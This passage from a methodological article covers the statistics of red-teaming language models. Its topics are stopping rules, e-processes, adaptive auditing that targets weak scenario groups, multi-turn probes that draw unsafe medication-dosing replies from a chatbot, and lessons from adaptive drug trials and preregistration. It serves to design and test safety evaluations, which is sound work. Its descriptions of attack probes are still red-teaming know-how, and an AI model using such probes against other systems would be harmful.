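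When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop guards against stopping too soon by multiplying the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target. None of the nine tests triggered this safeguard, since the lowest score was about 5%, but Pilditch tested it separately. The safeguard operates only near zero, so it covers rare failures only if the red team counts unsafe conversations as "successes". If the team counts safe conversations instead, the tool doesn't widen the interval for a model that is safe 99.5% of the time, and it stops early. A model that fails in 3% of conversations doesn't trigger the safeguard under either count.

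Arviv and colleagues tested their method on benchmark answers about images, and Pilditch used mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing tasks. Neither tested multi-turn attacks. A red team could still apply either method by scoring each whole conversation as one pass or failure, but it shouldn't expect the same reduction in testing. It would also have to meet Pilditch's two conditions. Items in a group must be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information, and they must run in random order, which AISI's testing software doesn't do by default. A tester who chooses each scenario based on the last one breaks both conditions. AISI's *Optimal stopping* suggests adopting the tool cautiously, by running the full test while the tool calculates where it would have stopped. A red team could learn from one such trial whether the reduction holds for its own conversations.

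### Stopping at any time

With an e-process, a running measure of the evidence against a null hypothesis, the tester can check the results after every conversation and stop for any reason. The measure starts at 1 and changes with each result, like a gambler's money in a game that the gambler can't expect to profit from if the null hypothesis is true.

Take the null hypothesis that at least 90% of conversations are safe. To place bets against it, the tester needs an alternative, say that 70% are safe. Each result multiplies the evidence by its probability under the alternative divided by its probability under the null hypothesis:

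failure: 0.30 / 0.10 = 3

pass: 0.70 / 0.90 ≈ 0.78

The tester rejects the null hypothesis when the evidence reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the 5% error allowance. Three straight failures are enough, since 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Four failures and five passes also give about 23, for example in this order:

| Conversation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
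| Evidence | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 12.7 | 9.9 | 7.7 | 23.1 |

If exactly 90% of conversations are safe, the average multiplier is 0.9 × (0.70/0.90) + 0.1 × 3 = 1, so the evidence doesn't grow on average. If more than 90% are safe, it shrinks on average. By Ville's inequality, a quantity that starts at 1, never goes below zero and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This 5% limit covers all possible stopping points together, so the tester can stop at any of them and doesn't need a schedule. But evidence that stays below 20 doesn't show that the model is 90% safe.

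The choice of 70% affects how fast the test is but not whether it is valid. If the model really fails in 30% of conversations, the evidence takes a little over 20 conversations on average to reach 20. At a failure rate of 20%, it takes well over 150. At 15%, the null hypothesis is still false, but the evidence tends to shrink because each failure makes up for only about four passes. A tester who doesn't know what failure rate to expect can run several bets and average them. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) does this in an audit of whether companies that resell access to AI models deliver the reasoning effort customers pay for. If either of two equally weighted bets reaches 40, the average is at least 20. Running both and reporting only the better one would break the guarantee.

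In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulation with 20 planned looks, the group-sequential design detected a real effect 86.1% of the time and the e-process 72.3%. When they monitored the data continuously, the e-process detected the effect more often. A group-sequential design is therefore the better choice for a team that can keep to a schedule of planned looks, and an e-process is better for a team that will monitor results continuously.

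An e-process can also produce an interval. The tester runs one for every possible failure rate and keeps the rates that the evidence hasn't ruled out. *CELEUS* (2026) uses such intervals to stop at a stated precision. In a simulation, its intervals missed the true rate 2.1% of the time, within the 5% allowed. An earlier method that also updated its interval during testing missed it 16.1% of the time. On three benchmarks, *CELEUS* needed between 3,156 and 5,840 labelled examples to reach a width of five percentage points. That was 54% to 62% fewer than a simpler e-process needed, but an ordinary fixed-size sample would need at most about 1,540.

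### Why each bet should be a conversation

The guarantee fails if testers count each reply in a ten-turn conversation as a separate bet. The average multiplier has to be at most 1 given everything that has happened so far, and a model that has just failed is more likely to fail again, as the *TAF-MED* conversations showed.

Suppose every conversation has three turns, 90% of conversations are safe throughout, and every reply in the other 10% is a failure. The null hypothesis is true, whether it concerns conversations or replies. If the tester treats each reply as a separate bet, one bad conversation multiplies the evidence by 27, which is enough to reject the null. The first conversation is bad 10% of the time, so after one conversation the chance of a false rejection is already twice the allowed 5%. If the tester treats each conversation as one bet, a bad conversation multiplies the evidence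 by only 3.

Running a scenario more than once causes the same problem when the hypothesis is about scenarios in general, so the simplest design is to draw a new scenario at random for each bet and run it once.

A turn can serve as a bet if the null hypothesis limits the chance of failure given the history. For example, it could state that after any history without a failure, at most 10% of next replies are unsafe. The same multipliers then work turn by turn until the first failure. But this is a much stronger claim about the model, and one unusual kind of history could make it false. *E-valuator* (2025), which monitors an AI agent's work step by step, takes the dependence between steps into account. As *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains, it compares how probable the whole sequence of scores so far would be in a successful run and in an unsuccessful one. In practice, these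 probabilities have to be estimated from earlier runs, which weakens the guarantee.

### When the tester also chooses the scenarios

So far the scenarios have come in random order, but red-teamers prefer to follow up on weaknesses. Suppose a model is safe in 95% of the medication scenarios and always fails in the other 5%. The hypothesis that it is safe in at least 90% of them is true, yet a tester who has found where it fails can pick three of those scenarios and reach 27.

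*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) solves this by changing the hypothesis. Its "model's null" is that the system meets a performance threshold in every group that makes up at least a set share of all cases, such as 5%. The tester may choose any such group, in any order and for any reason, but must draw the next case at random from it. In the medication example, the model's null is false because the weak spot makes up 5% of the scenarios, so reaching 27 is now a correct finding.

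The "auditor's null" is the hypothesis that the tester's strategy finds a failing group within the first *m* cases and keeps choosing failing groups after that. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully reject it before case *m*, because the tester might still be about to find a weakness. From case *m* onwards, passes count as evidence against this null. With a threshold of 90% and a bet on 95%, each pass multiplies the evidence by about 1.06 and each failure halves it. The evidence takes 56 straight passes to reach 20, compared with three straight failures for the model's null.

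The audit stops when either measure reaches 20. The tester doesn't have to divide the error allowance between them, because the two hypotheses can't both be true. But both can be false if a failing group exists and the tester doesn't find it, in which case the system passes the audit despite its weakness. Zhou and colleagues prove that this gap closes as *m* grows, provided the tester's strategy settles on a failing group whenever one exists. There is no guarantee that a person working from hunches will do so.

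The test of the method used 448 science questions, with simulated right and wrong answers and a threshold of 85%. In some versions the simulated model was weak at chemistry. A tester who knew the weak spot detected it after about 15 to 25 questions. Among the testers who had to learn as they went, the most successful also adjusted the size of their bets and allowed for a slow start. Testers who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed models that had a serious weakness. No method reported a weakness when the model had none.

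A second test used real data from a program that extracts facts, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The program agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and 11 of these fell below the threshold of 83%. The adaptive tester sampled the weaker categories more often (the correlation between accuracy and sampling frequency was −0.84). It needed fewer cases to show that the program wasn't robust than every fixed plan except one that started with knowledge of a weak category. Neither test involved a conversation. Red teams also usually write their scenarios instead of drawing them from real use, so they may not know how common a group of scenarios is. In that case, a rejection shows that the model fails on some group, but that group may make up much less than 5% of cases.

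Sampling of this kind can't be used to estimate the average failure rate. In the clinical test, the more the tester concentrated on weak categories, the further the program's accuracy on the audited cases would fall below 88%. *CART* (2026), an automated system that uses each result to choose its next attack, comes with the same warning that its results don't estimate failure rates in real deployment. The analyst can recover an average only if every remaining scenario has a known chance of selection that never falls too close to zero. The results can then be weighted, as in *CELEUS*. On its three benchmarks, unweighted averages were off by about one to two points, while the weighted ones were centred on the true value. A tester searching for weaknesses could also estimate the average from a random sample of scenarios kept out of that search.

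Even a tester who can freely choose when to stop and what to sample has to register the null hypothesis, the safety threshold, the smallest group that counts, the value of *m* and the error allowance. The branching rule, the horizon and the judge also have to be fixed, since otherwise the meaning of "failure" could change halfway through. The tester can change the bets as results come in but has to place each bet before seeing its result, so the registration needs a betting rule or the log needs a time stamp for every bet. The registration should also state the most that the team will spend and commit the team to reporting "inconclusive" if neither measure has reached 20 by then. The evidence should start at 1 only once, because a tester who resets it after a run of passes gets a new 5% chance of a false finding each time.

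## What adaptive trials in medicine teach

People who test drugs also want to react to results as they come in, and regulators let them if they planned the reaction in advance. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defined an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications" to a trial, based on data accumulating from its participants. The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) keeps that definition almost unchanged. It is the American edition of a guideline that regulators and drug companies are writing through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Under this definition, researchers put every possible change into the protocol before the trial begins. If a monitoring committee proposes a new dose because of an unexpected result, the change may be sensible, but it doesn't make the trial adaptive.

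The ICH endorsed its draft in June 2025. The FDA still lists it as a draft not for implementation, so the FDA's 2019 guidance continues to apply in the United States.

Planned changes to a trial can be extensive. In AWARD-5, a diabetes trial that Sokolova and Sokolov describe, researchers started with seven doses of the drug dulaglutide, analysed the results every two weeks, and chose two doses to continue with, without pausing enrolment. The FDA draft nevertheless advises researchers to keep adaptations few and simple in trials meant to confirm that a drug works, and to justify each one against alternatives, including a design with no adaptation. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that drug companies objected, arguing that adaptive designs seem to need more justification than fixed ones. The regulators' demand seems reasonable for red-teaming.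 Every gate introduces judge errors and selection, so a team should be able to explain why a fixed script wouldn't answer the question.

Regulators define an adaptive design as one in which the study itself changes as data accumulate. Most conditional protocols don't meet that definition, because the same rule picks the probe in the first scenario and in the last. The rule adjusts only how each conversation proceeds, based on that conversation's history, and medicine has a different design for that kind of adjustment.

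### Randomising again after a response

If a patient's first drug for depression doesn't help, the doctor may raise the dose, add a second drug or switch. In *An experimental design for the development of adaptive treatment strategies*, the statistician Susan Murphy (2005) set out a way to compare whole plans of this kind, the sequential multiple assignment randomised trial (SMART). Researchers first assign each patient a treatment at random. After a set time, they classify each patient's response and randomly assign patients in at least one class again, this time among the options for that class.

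Testing first and second treatments in separate trials can miss the best sequence, because a first treatment can have delayed effects. The one that looks best after eight weeks may not be the best start to a longer plan. Similarly, in a conversation, a harmless question about tablet sizes might produce no failures at the second turn but many at the third. A tester who chose second probes by their immediate results would discard the question.

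*Treatment Sequencing for Childhood ADHD* (Pelham, Fabiano and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of this kind, in which 146 children aged 5 to 12 were treated for one school year. The researchers randomly assigned each child to start with either a low dose of the stimulant methylphenidate or a modest behavioural programme of eight group sessions for the parents and a daily report card from the teacher. After eight weeks, and monthly from then on, they checked whether the treatment was enough. They randomly assigned children who needed more to either a stronger version of the same treatment or the addition of the other one.

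The trial therefore contained four embedded rules, which are complete plans for what to do after each response. One was "start with the behavioural programme, and add medication if the child needs more". A child who did well on the behavioural programme alone provides evidence about two rules, because neither would have changed that child's treatment.

Children who began with the behavioural programme broke fewer classroom rules at the end of the year than those who began with medication. Among children who needed more help, adding medication to the behavioural programme also worked better than the reverse, even though both groups ended up with both treatments. Part of the reason may be that parents attended the training much more reliably when it came first. A red team could miss an effect like this if it measured each probe separately and assumed the order made no difference.

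### Two embedded rules in the medication test

The 300 medication scenarios described earlier have the same structure, because a random draw chose between probes A and B after each of the 210 safe first replies. Suppose the model then fails in 60% of conversations after probe A, 40% after B and 50% after C:

| First reply | Next step | Conversations | Failures | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Stop | 60 | 60 | 1 |
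| Partial | Probe C | 30 | 15 | 1 |
| Safe | Probe A | 105 | 63 | 2 |
| Safe | Probe B | 105 | 42 | 2 |

This study contains two embedded rules, which differ only in what follows a safe reply. If the team had used probe A after every safe reply, the expected failure rate over all scenarios would be

0.20 + 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 67%.

With probe B it would be

0.20 + 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 53%.

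An analyst can get the same rates from the individual conversations by weighting them. To estimate the rate for the rule with probe A, the analyst takes every conversation that went as this rule prescribes. That includes all 60 that stopped, all 30 that got probe C and the 105 that got probe A. But under this rule 210 conversations would have received probe A, and the random draw sent half of them elsewhere. Each of the 105 therefore has to represent two conversations and gets a weight of 2. Chance played no part in what happened after an unsafe or partial reply, so those conversations represent only themselves. The weighted rate is

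(60 + 15 + 2 × 63) / (60 + 30 + 2 × 105) = 201/300 = 67%.

In general, a conversation's weight is 1 divided by the probability that the protocol would choose the probes it did, given the model's replies. If the draw had favoured probe A two to one, the weights after a safe reply would be 1.5 for A and 3 for B. With several random draws, the probabilities multiply. In the ADHD trial, a child who did well on the first treatment went through one 50/50 draw and would count twice, while a child who needed more treatment went through two and would count four times.

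Without weights, the estimated failure rate is 138/195, or 71%, for the rule with probe A and 117/195, or 60%, for the rule with probe B. Both are too high, because conversations that failed immediately make up 60 of the 195 when they should make up only 60 of 300. The gap between the rules also shrinks from 14 points to 11. The size of this error depends on how often a model fails at the first turn, so it would also distort a comparison between two models. Another mistake is to pool all 300 conversations, which gives 180 failures, or 60%. That rate is correct for a tester who tosses a coin after every safe reply, but not for either rule.

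The margin of error on the 14-point gap is about nine points, so this study could probably show which rule finds more failures, but not by how much.

Weighting works only if the assignment probabilities are known. If a human tester overrides the random draw because probe B "obviously won't work here", the chance that the conversation would have received probe A is unknown. The FDA draft generally recommends methods that stay valid when researchers depart from the planned rule, and recommends that the protocol say when a method requires strict adherence. Random assignment at a gate requires it, but researchers usually have more room for judgment about the number of scenarios.

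### Trying the design on invented data

CALGB 49907, a breast cancer trial, compared standard chemotherapy with the drug capecitabine in women aged 65 and over. The researchers planned for up to 1,800 patients. They stopped at 633, once the predicted probability of a meaningful answer passed 80% (Sokolova and Sokolov). Muss, Berry and colleagues (2009) reported in *Adjuvant Chemotherapy in Older Women with Early-Stage Breast Cancer* that patients on capecitabine were about twice as likely to relapse as those on standard chemotherapy.

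Researchers can't tell from the threshold alone how often a cautious-sounding rule like "stop at 80%" will lead to a false finding, so they simulate the trial at the design stage. They assume the treatments are equally good, run the simulation thousands of times, and count how often the rule would lead them to conclude that one treatment is better. If that happens too often, they tighten the rule and try again.

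Under the FDA draft, researchers who simulate a trial should report the false-positive rate and normally also the chance of detecting a real effect, the expected size and length of the trial, how often the confidence intervals contain the true value, and how far the estimates miss it on average. The simulations should cover the plausible range of assumptions and include a simple design for comparison. Some of the errors they uncover are large. For example, researchers who change the sample size after looking at the treatment effect and then analyse the data in the ordinary way can more than double the chance of a false finding.

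A red team can run this kind of simulation in an afternoon. It replaces the target model with a program that returns "unsafe", "partial" or "safe" with chosen probabilities, then runs the real testing software. For the medication test, the probability of detecting the 20-point difference between probes A and B is about 84%. For a 10-point difference, it would be only about 31%, and the team might prefer to drop one of the probes or write more scenarios. The simulated judge should make mistakes at the rate seen in a pilot, and the simulated service should sometimes return errors. Unlike a formula, running the real software also exposes bugs in the branching code.

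A simulation's results are reliable only if its assumptions are realistic. If a team simulates every scenario with the same chance of failure, but some scenarios in the real set are much harder than others, its margins of error will be wrong, especially if it plans to run each scenario several times.

### Keeping interim results from people who could act on them

In March 2015, Orexigen published early trial results that were meant to stay confidential, in connection with a patent. The trial, with nearly 9,000 patients, was testing whether the company's weight-loss drug, a combination of naltrexone and bupropion, increased the risk of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. At a quarter of the planned number of events, 35 had occurred on the drug and 59 on placebo, which looked like a 41% reduction in risk.

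The reduction didn't last. *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016) reported 90 events on the drug and 102 on placebo at the halfway point, which means 55 events on the drug and 43 on placebo occurred between the two looks. By then the trial's leaders had ended it early because of the disclosure, and it remained unknown whether the drug was safe for the heart.

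According to the FDA draft, a leak of this kind does harm even if the figures are accurate. Doctors who believe they know which treatment is better may enrol different patients, and patients who think they are on the worse treatment may drop out. No statistical method can correct for such changes afterwards. The draft therefore recommends that only an independent committee, with its own statisticians, see results by treatment group. It also warns that a planned change can reveal the result. If the new sample size depends on the size of the effect, anyone who knows the formula can calculate the effect from the sample size. A rule with only two or three possible sample sizes reveals much less.

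Seeing the interim failure rate may change how people behave, even though it doesn't directly affect the language model. Human testers who hear that the model has failed only twice in 100 conversations may try harder, or give up. People labelling borderline replies may become stricter. Worst of all, the developer may change the model, which is the thing being tested. Red teams have one advantage over hospitals because software can apply the whole rule. A program can check the results after each batch and display only "continue" or "stop". Sokolova and Sokolov describe a similar idea from the statistician Donald Berry, in which a computer makes the changes to a trial by following an algorithm fixed in advance.

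### Exaggerated effects after an early stop

Even a valid stopping rule tends to stop a study when its results exaggerate the effect. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early because the treatment seemed to work with 424 trials of the same questions that had not. The relative risk in the stopped trials was on average 0.71 times that in the others. For example, if a treatment cut deaths by 20% in the completed trials, the cut in a typical stopped trial would be about 43% (0.8 × 0.71 ≈ 0.57). Having a formal stopping rule made no clear difference to the exaggeration, which was largest in trials with fewer than 500 events.

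This comparison probably overstates the problem, because the completed trials are also a selected group that excludes any trials that happened to have very strong early results. But the direction of the effect isn't in doubt, and a small calculation shows how it arises. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 30%. A team checks the results after 20 conversations, stops if at least ten have failed, and otherwise continues to 100. About one study in 20 will stop early. The average reported failure rate will be 52% in those studies and 29.8% in the rest. The average across all the studies is 30.9%, close to the true rate, but anyone who reads only a study that stopped early will greatly overestimate how often the model fails.

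Choosing the best of several options at an interim look has a similar effect, as the FDA draft points out. If four probes all have a true failure rate of 50% and the team tries each in 50 conversations, the highest of the four observed rates will be about 57% on average. A team that keeps the probe with the highest rate and includes those 50 conversations in its final estimate will still tend to overestimate the failure rate somewhat.

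Estimates can be adjusted for early stopping, and the draft recommends the adjusted figures over the raw ones. It also calls for two analyses, one with the data available at the moment of stopping and one that adds the data that arrived afterwards. Red teams that run many conversations in parallel will face the same situation, because dozens may be unfinished when the stopping rule is met. Letting them finish and reporting both rates takes little effort, whereas discarding the late ones would hide any sign that the early result was a fluke.

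### Allocation that follows the results

Response-adaptive randomisation changes the odds of each treatment as results come in, so that more patients get whichever one is doing better. Its best-known failure is a trial of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), which uses a machine to do the work of a newborn's failing lungs. In *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985) assigned babies as if by drawing balls from an urn, which started with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional care. After each success they added a ball for the same treatment, and after each death a ball for the other.

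The first baby got ECMO and survived, the second got conventional care and died, and the remaining ten all got ECMO and survived. With only one baby in the control group, many doctors were not convinced. If exactly one of the 12 babies was going to die whatever the doctors did, the chance that it would be the single control is 1 in 12, even before allowing for the unusual way the babies were assigned.

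They might have been if the groups had been more equal, since ECMO does save lives. In a British trial reported in 1996, 30 of 93 babies died with ECMO and 54 of 92 without it. The 1985 design spared babies an inferior treatment, as intended, but left so little evidence about the alternative that other researchers had to run more trials, in which more babies received conventional care.

A red team that runs most of its conversations with the probe that has produced the most failures so far will likewise learn very little about the other probes. It also becomes vulnerable to drift. Suppose probes A and B each make the target model fail in 40% of conversations. The team runs 100 conversations with each. By luck A looks slightly better, so the team uses it for 160 of the next 200. Meanwhile the provider has updated a safety filter, and the failure rate has dropped to 20% for both probes.

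| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| After the update | 32 of 160 | 8 of 40 |
| Total | 72 of 260 (28%) | 48 of 140 (34%) |

The table shows the expected number of failures. Probe B now looks six or seven points more effective only because more of its conversations took place before the update.

The FDA draft raises the same concern about diseases for which care is changing quickly. REMAP-CAP, a trial of pneumonia treatments, faced this problem on a large scale. According to Sokolova and Sokolov, it began enrolling Covid-19 patients within two days of the pandemic's declaration and eventually randomised over 24,000 patients across 66 treatments in 15 countries. Its statistical model adjusts for the period in which each patient joined, so that improvements in general care aren't counted as treatment effects. A red team can likewise compare probes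 within each period. Changing the allocation only once or twice, at fixed points, keeps those periods large enough to be useful, and guaranteeing each probe a minimum share prevents the control group from ending up with a single member.

### A planned rule that people disputed

Planning a rule in advance doesn't ensure that people will accept its result. Biogen tested aducanumab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease, in two identical trials, EMERGE (1,638 patients) and ENGAGE (1,647 patients). The plan included a futility analysis about halfway through, and Biogen would stop if both trials had less than a 20% chance of success. To calculate those chances, the statisticians assumed that the drug worked equally well in both trials and used the pooled data to predict the rest of each. Both chances came out below 20%, and Biogen stopped the trials in March 2019.

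More data had arrived while the statisticians were doing the analysis. In October Biogen announced that, with these data included, EMERGE had met its main goal. In the final figures, patients on the high dose declined 22% less than those on placebo in EMERGE, but 2% more in ENGAGE. The two trials' results had been diverging, which made the assumption behind pooling them doubtful. In November 2020 most of the FDA's outside advisers found the evidence unconvincing. The agency still granted accelerated approval in June 2021, on the ground that the drug removes amyloid plaques from the brain. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024.

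Defenders of the drug could argue that a bad stopping rule had ended a successful trial, and critics could reply that Biogen had picked the better of two trials after seeing both. Both arguments had some merit, and the registered plan couldn't resolve the dispute because it had no rule for what to conclude if the two trials gave conflicting results.

The FDA draft generally recommends nonbinding futility rules, which researchers may override without raising the false-positive rate, because the rate is calculated as if the study would continue regardless of the rule. A company in Biogen's position can then continue one of two trials after seeing their results diverge. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a rule that stops a study for success.

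A red team could easily repeat the pooling mistake. Suppose it tests a chatbot in English and Japanese, and plans to abandon the study if the combined failure rate is under 10% at the halfway point. If the rate is 2% in English and 14% in Japanese, the combined rate is 8%, so the team would stop both tests and miss a serious problem in Japanese. Separate rules for the two languages would avoid this. So would a nonbinding rule with a stated reason for overriding it, such as a gap of more than five percentage points between the languages.

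### Reporting what changed and why

Medical journals expect reports of randomised trials to follow a checklist called CONSORT. In 2020 Dimairo, Pallmann and colleagues published an extension for adaptive trials, *The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement*, after consulting specialists in 21 countries. It adds seven items to the checklist and modifies nine.

Under the new items, researchers describe the changes they planned, the information that would trigger them, how they kept interim results confidential, and which statistical methods they used to allow for the adaptations. They then report the decisions they made, how these compared with the planned criteria, and the interim results behind each decision. They also summarise the participants at each stage, so readers can see whether the population changed, and say where to find the full statistical plan.

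Almost all of this applies directly to a red-team study. For the medication test, the item on decisions would require the team to report how many conversations reached each gate, which probe followed, and every case where the software or a tester didn't follow the rule. The item on participants needs some adapting, because the "population" includes the target model as well as the scenarios. For each batch, the team would report the model version, the dates and the mix of scenarios. In the safety filter example, a reader could then see that something had changed between the two batches, even if the team hadn't noticed.

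The checklist lets readers distinguish planned changes from improvised ones, and few red-team reports give enough detail for that. It doesn't specify which design to use, and a badly designed trial can satisfy every item.

### Where the comparison fails

Most of the statistical lessons apply to red-teaming because they follow from chance and selection, whether or not the subject is a person. Testing a chatbot requires weighting, simulation and caution about early results as much as testing a drug does. The ethical arguments for adapting a trial mostly don't apply, and red-teaming avoids some of the practical limits on medical trials.

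The largest difference is that a tester can reset a model, whereas a doctor can't return a patient to the state of eight weeks ago and try the other drug. A red team can save the 210 conversations with a safe first reply and use history replay to send both probes to each one. That takes 210 extra replies, cuts the margin of error on the gap between the rules from about nine points to seven or less, and makes the weights unnecessary. But the number of replies needed to follow every branch grows quickly as gates are added, so random assignment with weights is still the more practical way to study long protocols.

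Resetting also makes exaggerated results easier to correct. When a medical trial stops early, doctors may refuse to assign more patients to the treatment that did worse, so nobody may ever repeat the trial. A red team that stops early can run 300 new conversations the next day and report the failure rate from those alone. It should do so before publishing a surprising number, if the same version of the model is still available.

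A drug's formula stays fixed during a trial, but a developer can change a language model overnight, and may have good reason to if testing reveals something dangerous. Keeping interim results confidential therefore matters more in some red-team studies than in medicine. It is also harder, because it would be wrong to hide a serious failure from the only people who can fix it. A reasonable compromise is to pass on individual dangerous transcripts at once, keep the running failure rates confidential, and treat any changed model as a new target with its own results.

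Testers also have different obligations from doctors. Researchers owe patients in a trial protection from a treatment that is clearly worse, and this duty is the main argument for stopping a trial early and for shifting patients towards the treatment that seems to be working. Testers have no such duty to a target model, so a team that wants to measure a failure rate can usually keep the allocation equal and run every planned conversation, which avoids many of the problems in the ECMO trial. Its remaining reasons to adapt are cost and, where people write the probes or read the replies, sparing them unpleasant work. A team that wants to find new weaknesses, however, has good reason to follow the most successful probe.

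Drug regulators strictly limit stopping a trial early for success but let researchers stop for futility fairly freely. Ending a safety test because it has found too few failures to be worth continuing resembles a futility stop, but a developer may read it as evidence that the model is safe. A red team should therefore require as much evidence for that decision as a drug trial needs to stop for success.

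## Writing the registration: contents, secrecy and changes

A team can fit the plan for the medication test on two or three pages, with the scenarios, probes and software attached as files. The example below covers the version with 300 scenarios, in which a random draw picks probe A or probe B after a safe first reply.

| Field | Entry | Misuse it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and estimand | Sending probe A after a safe reply finds more failures than sending probe B. The estimand is the difference between these two rules in the share of scenarios with an unsafe reply by turn two. | Choosing among several success rates after seeing them |
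| Model and dates | The provider's full model ID, temperature 1, a limit of 2,000 tokens per reply; all runs between 11 and 15 January 2027 | Switching versions after a disappointing first run |
| Scenarios | 300 dosing questions, a random draw from 1,200 that two pharmacists wrote; file attached | Adding or dropping scenarios to move the rate |
| Probes | Exact wording of A, B and C; file attached | Rewording a probe until it works |
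| Gate labels and judge | Unsafe: names a dose without first asking about other medicines, whatever else the reply contains. Partial: some guidance on dosing but no figure. Safe: anything else. The same labels score the outcome. Judge's model ID, instructions and settings attached. | Reinterpreting borderline replies |
| Branching table | Unsafe: stop. Partial: send C. Safe: send A or B. | Improvising when a reply looks promising |
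| Randomisation | Software picks A or B with equal probability, and nobody can override it | Saving a favourite probe for the easier scenarios |
| Retries and errors | Empty or cut-off reply: retry twice. Service error: resend up to five times. After that, end the conversation as incomplete. No other retries. | Asking again whenever the model refuses |
| Horizon | Two turns | Extending conversations until the model fails |
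| Repeats | One conversation per scenario | Reporting the best of several runs |
| Stopping rule | All 300 scenarios, with no look at failure rates before the end | Stopping at a lucky moment |
| Primary analysis | Weighted failure rate for each rule, with double weight after a safe first reply; 95% bootstrap interval over scenarios. The claim holds if the whole interval for the difference is above zero. | Trying several tests and keeping one |
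| Missing data | Incomplete conversations count as no failure; a second analysis counts them as failures | Excluding inconvenient replies |
| Exploratory analyses | Results by type of medicine; failures after probe C | Presenting a chance pattern as a prediction |

The definition of "safe" is the loosest entry. It covers both a refusal and a question about other medicines, so probes A and B have to make sense after either. A team that wants to answer the model's questions has to add a fourth class before the first run.

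The testing software also implements the rule, and its version may differ from the written one. If the registration allows two retries and the code makes three, the team could later defend either number. The team should therefore attach the code and state which version counts if the two differ.

### Pilots and stages

The specimen omits how the team arrived at probe A. Vaccaro's template has a field for this pilot history, including whether early results shaped the hypotheses. An entry for the medication test might be: "We tried four wordings of probe A and two of probe B on 40 spare scenarios with the previous model version. We kept the wording of each that produced the most failures." Readers would then know that probe A had twice as many chances to produce a strong wording. The comparison on new scenarios is still fair to the two final wordings, but it is weaker evidence about the strategies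 behind them.

Researchers using the template also attest that they haven't started collecting data. If a study needs a pilot to settle part of the design, they can register the first stage together with rules for adjusting the next one. In Vaccaro's example, if the model's accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, the researchers add 500 tokens of context, and if it is above 90%, they use harder items from a backup set. These rules help when a task is so hard or so easy that every condition gets the same score.

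In red-teaming, however, a very low failure rate in the pilot may be the finding. A rule that adds more forceful probes whenever fewer than 5% of conversations fail would move the test away from the users it was meant to represent. If the team could apply the rule repeatedly, it would keep escalating until the model failed. A staged rule that adjusts only the number of scenarios is safer. The specimen relies on about 210 safe first replies, since only those lead to probe A or B. The team could register that the number of scenarios will be 210 divided by the pilot's share of safe first replies, up to a maximum of 600. A share of 70% gives 300 scenarios, and 50% gives 420.

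In Lin's workflow for psychological research on language models, researchers first register how they will develop and validate their measuring instrument. Once the instrument works, they update the registration with the final experimental protocol before collecting the main data. Unlike Vaccaro's staged option, which requires researchers to list the possible second stages at the outset, Lin's workflow lets them write the second stage after finishing the first.

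Lin's order works well for validating the judge. A team can first register a plan to compare the judge with human labels on a few hundred replies, then set the required level of agreement for the main study after seeing what is achievable. This avoids the mistake that ended Zhu and Zhang's study. But everything the team learns in the first stage can influence the second. If the validation replies come from the target model, the team will already know roughly how often that model fails when the team writes the protocol. Using replies from other models avoids this, but the team then needs a smaller check that the judge works equally well on the target.

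Lin also asks for a plan for multiple comparisons, because a study with many prompts, settings and models will produce some significant results by chance. The researchers name a small group of confirmatory tests and apply a correction such as Holm's. With three tests, the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.017 (0.05/3), the next below 0.025 and the largest below 0.05. Testing stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. For results from an open-ended search, the researchers report intervals but don't claim significance. The specimen has only one confirmatory comparison, so it needs no correction.

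Official guidance is less demanding. In July 2026, ten public bodies published the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, which advises outside evaluators on automated tests of language models. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan. The document excludes red-teaming and tests of how models are inclined to behave, so it sets no requirements for a study like the medication test. Its advice is still relevant because red teams face the same temptations as the evaluators it addresses.

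Evaluators should define what they are measuring "precisely and in advance". They should record each change to prompts or settings between runs, the reason for it and its effect on the results, including settings they abandoned. They should also divide the test items into three separate sets: two to five items for a first look, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final result. The document doesn't include instructions to put a dated plan where outsiders can see it, fix the analysis beforehand or report departures from the plan. Its glossary calls preregistration best practice and describes it as approving the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before the evaluators start setting up the model for testing. This sets a stricter deadline than most registrations, but an organisation could do all of it internally.

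A held-out set of scenarios gives some of the protection of a registration, because probes tuned on other scenarios can't have been fitted to the quirks of the final ones. But the team could still choose the estimand or the treatment of empty replies afterwards. The suggested percentages also suit large benchmarks better than a set of 300 scenarios. Keeping only 75 scenarios for the final run would double the margin of error on the difference between probes A and B, from about nine points to 18. The document notes that the absolute size of each set matters more than the percentages, so the medication team should write extra scenarios for tuning and keep all 300 for the result.

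### Keeping the protocol secret

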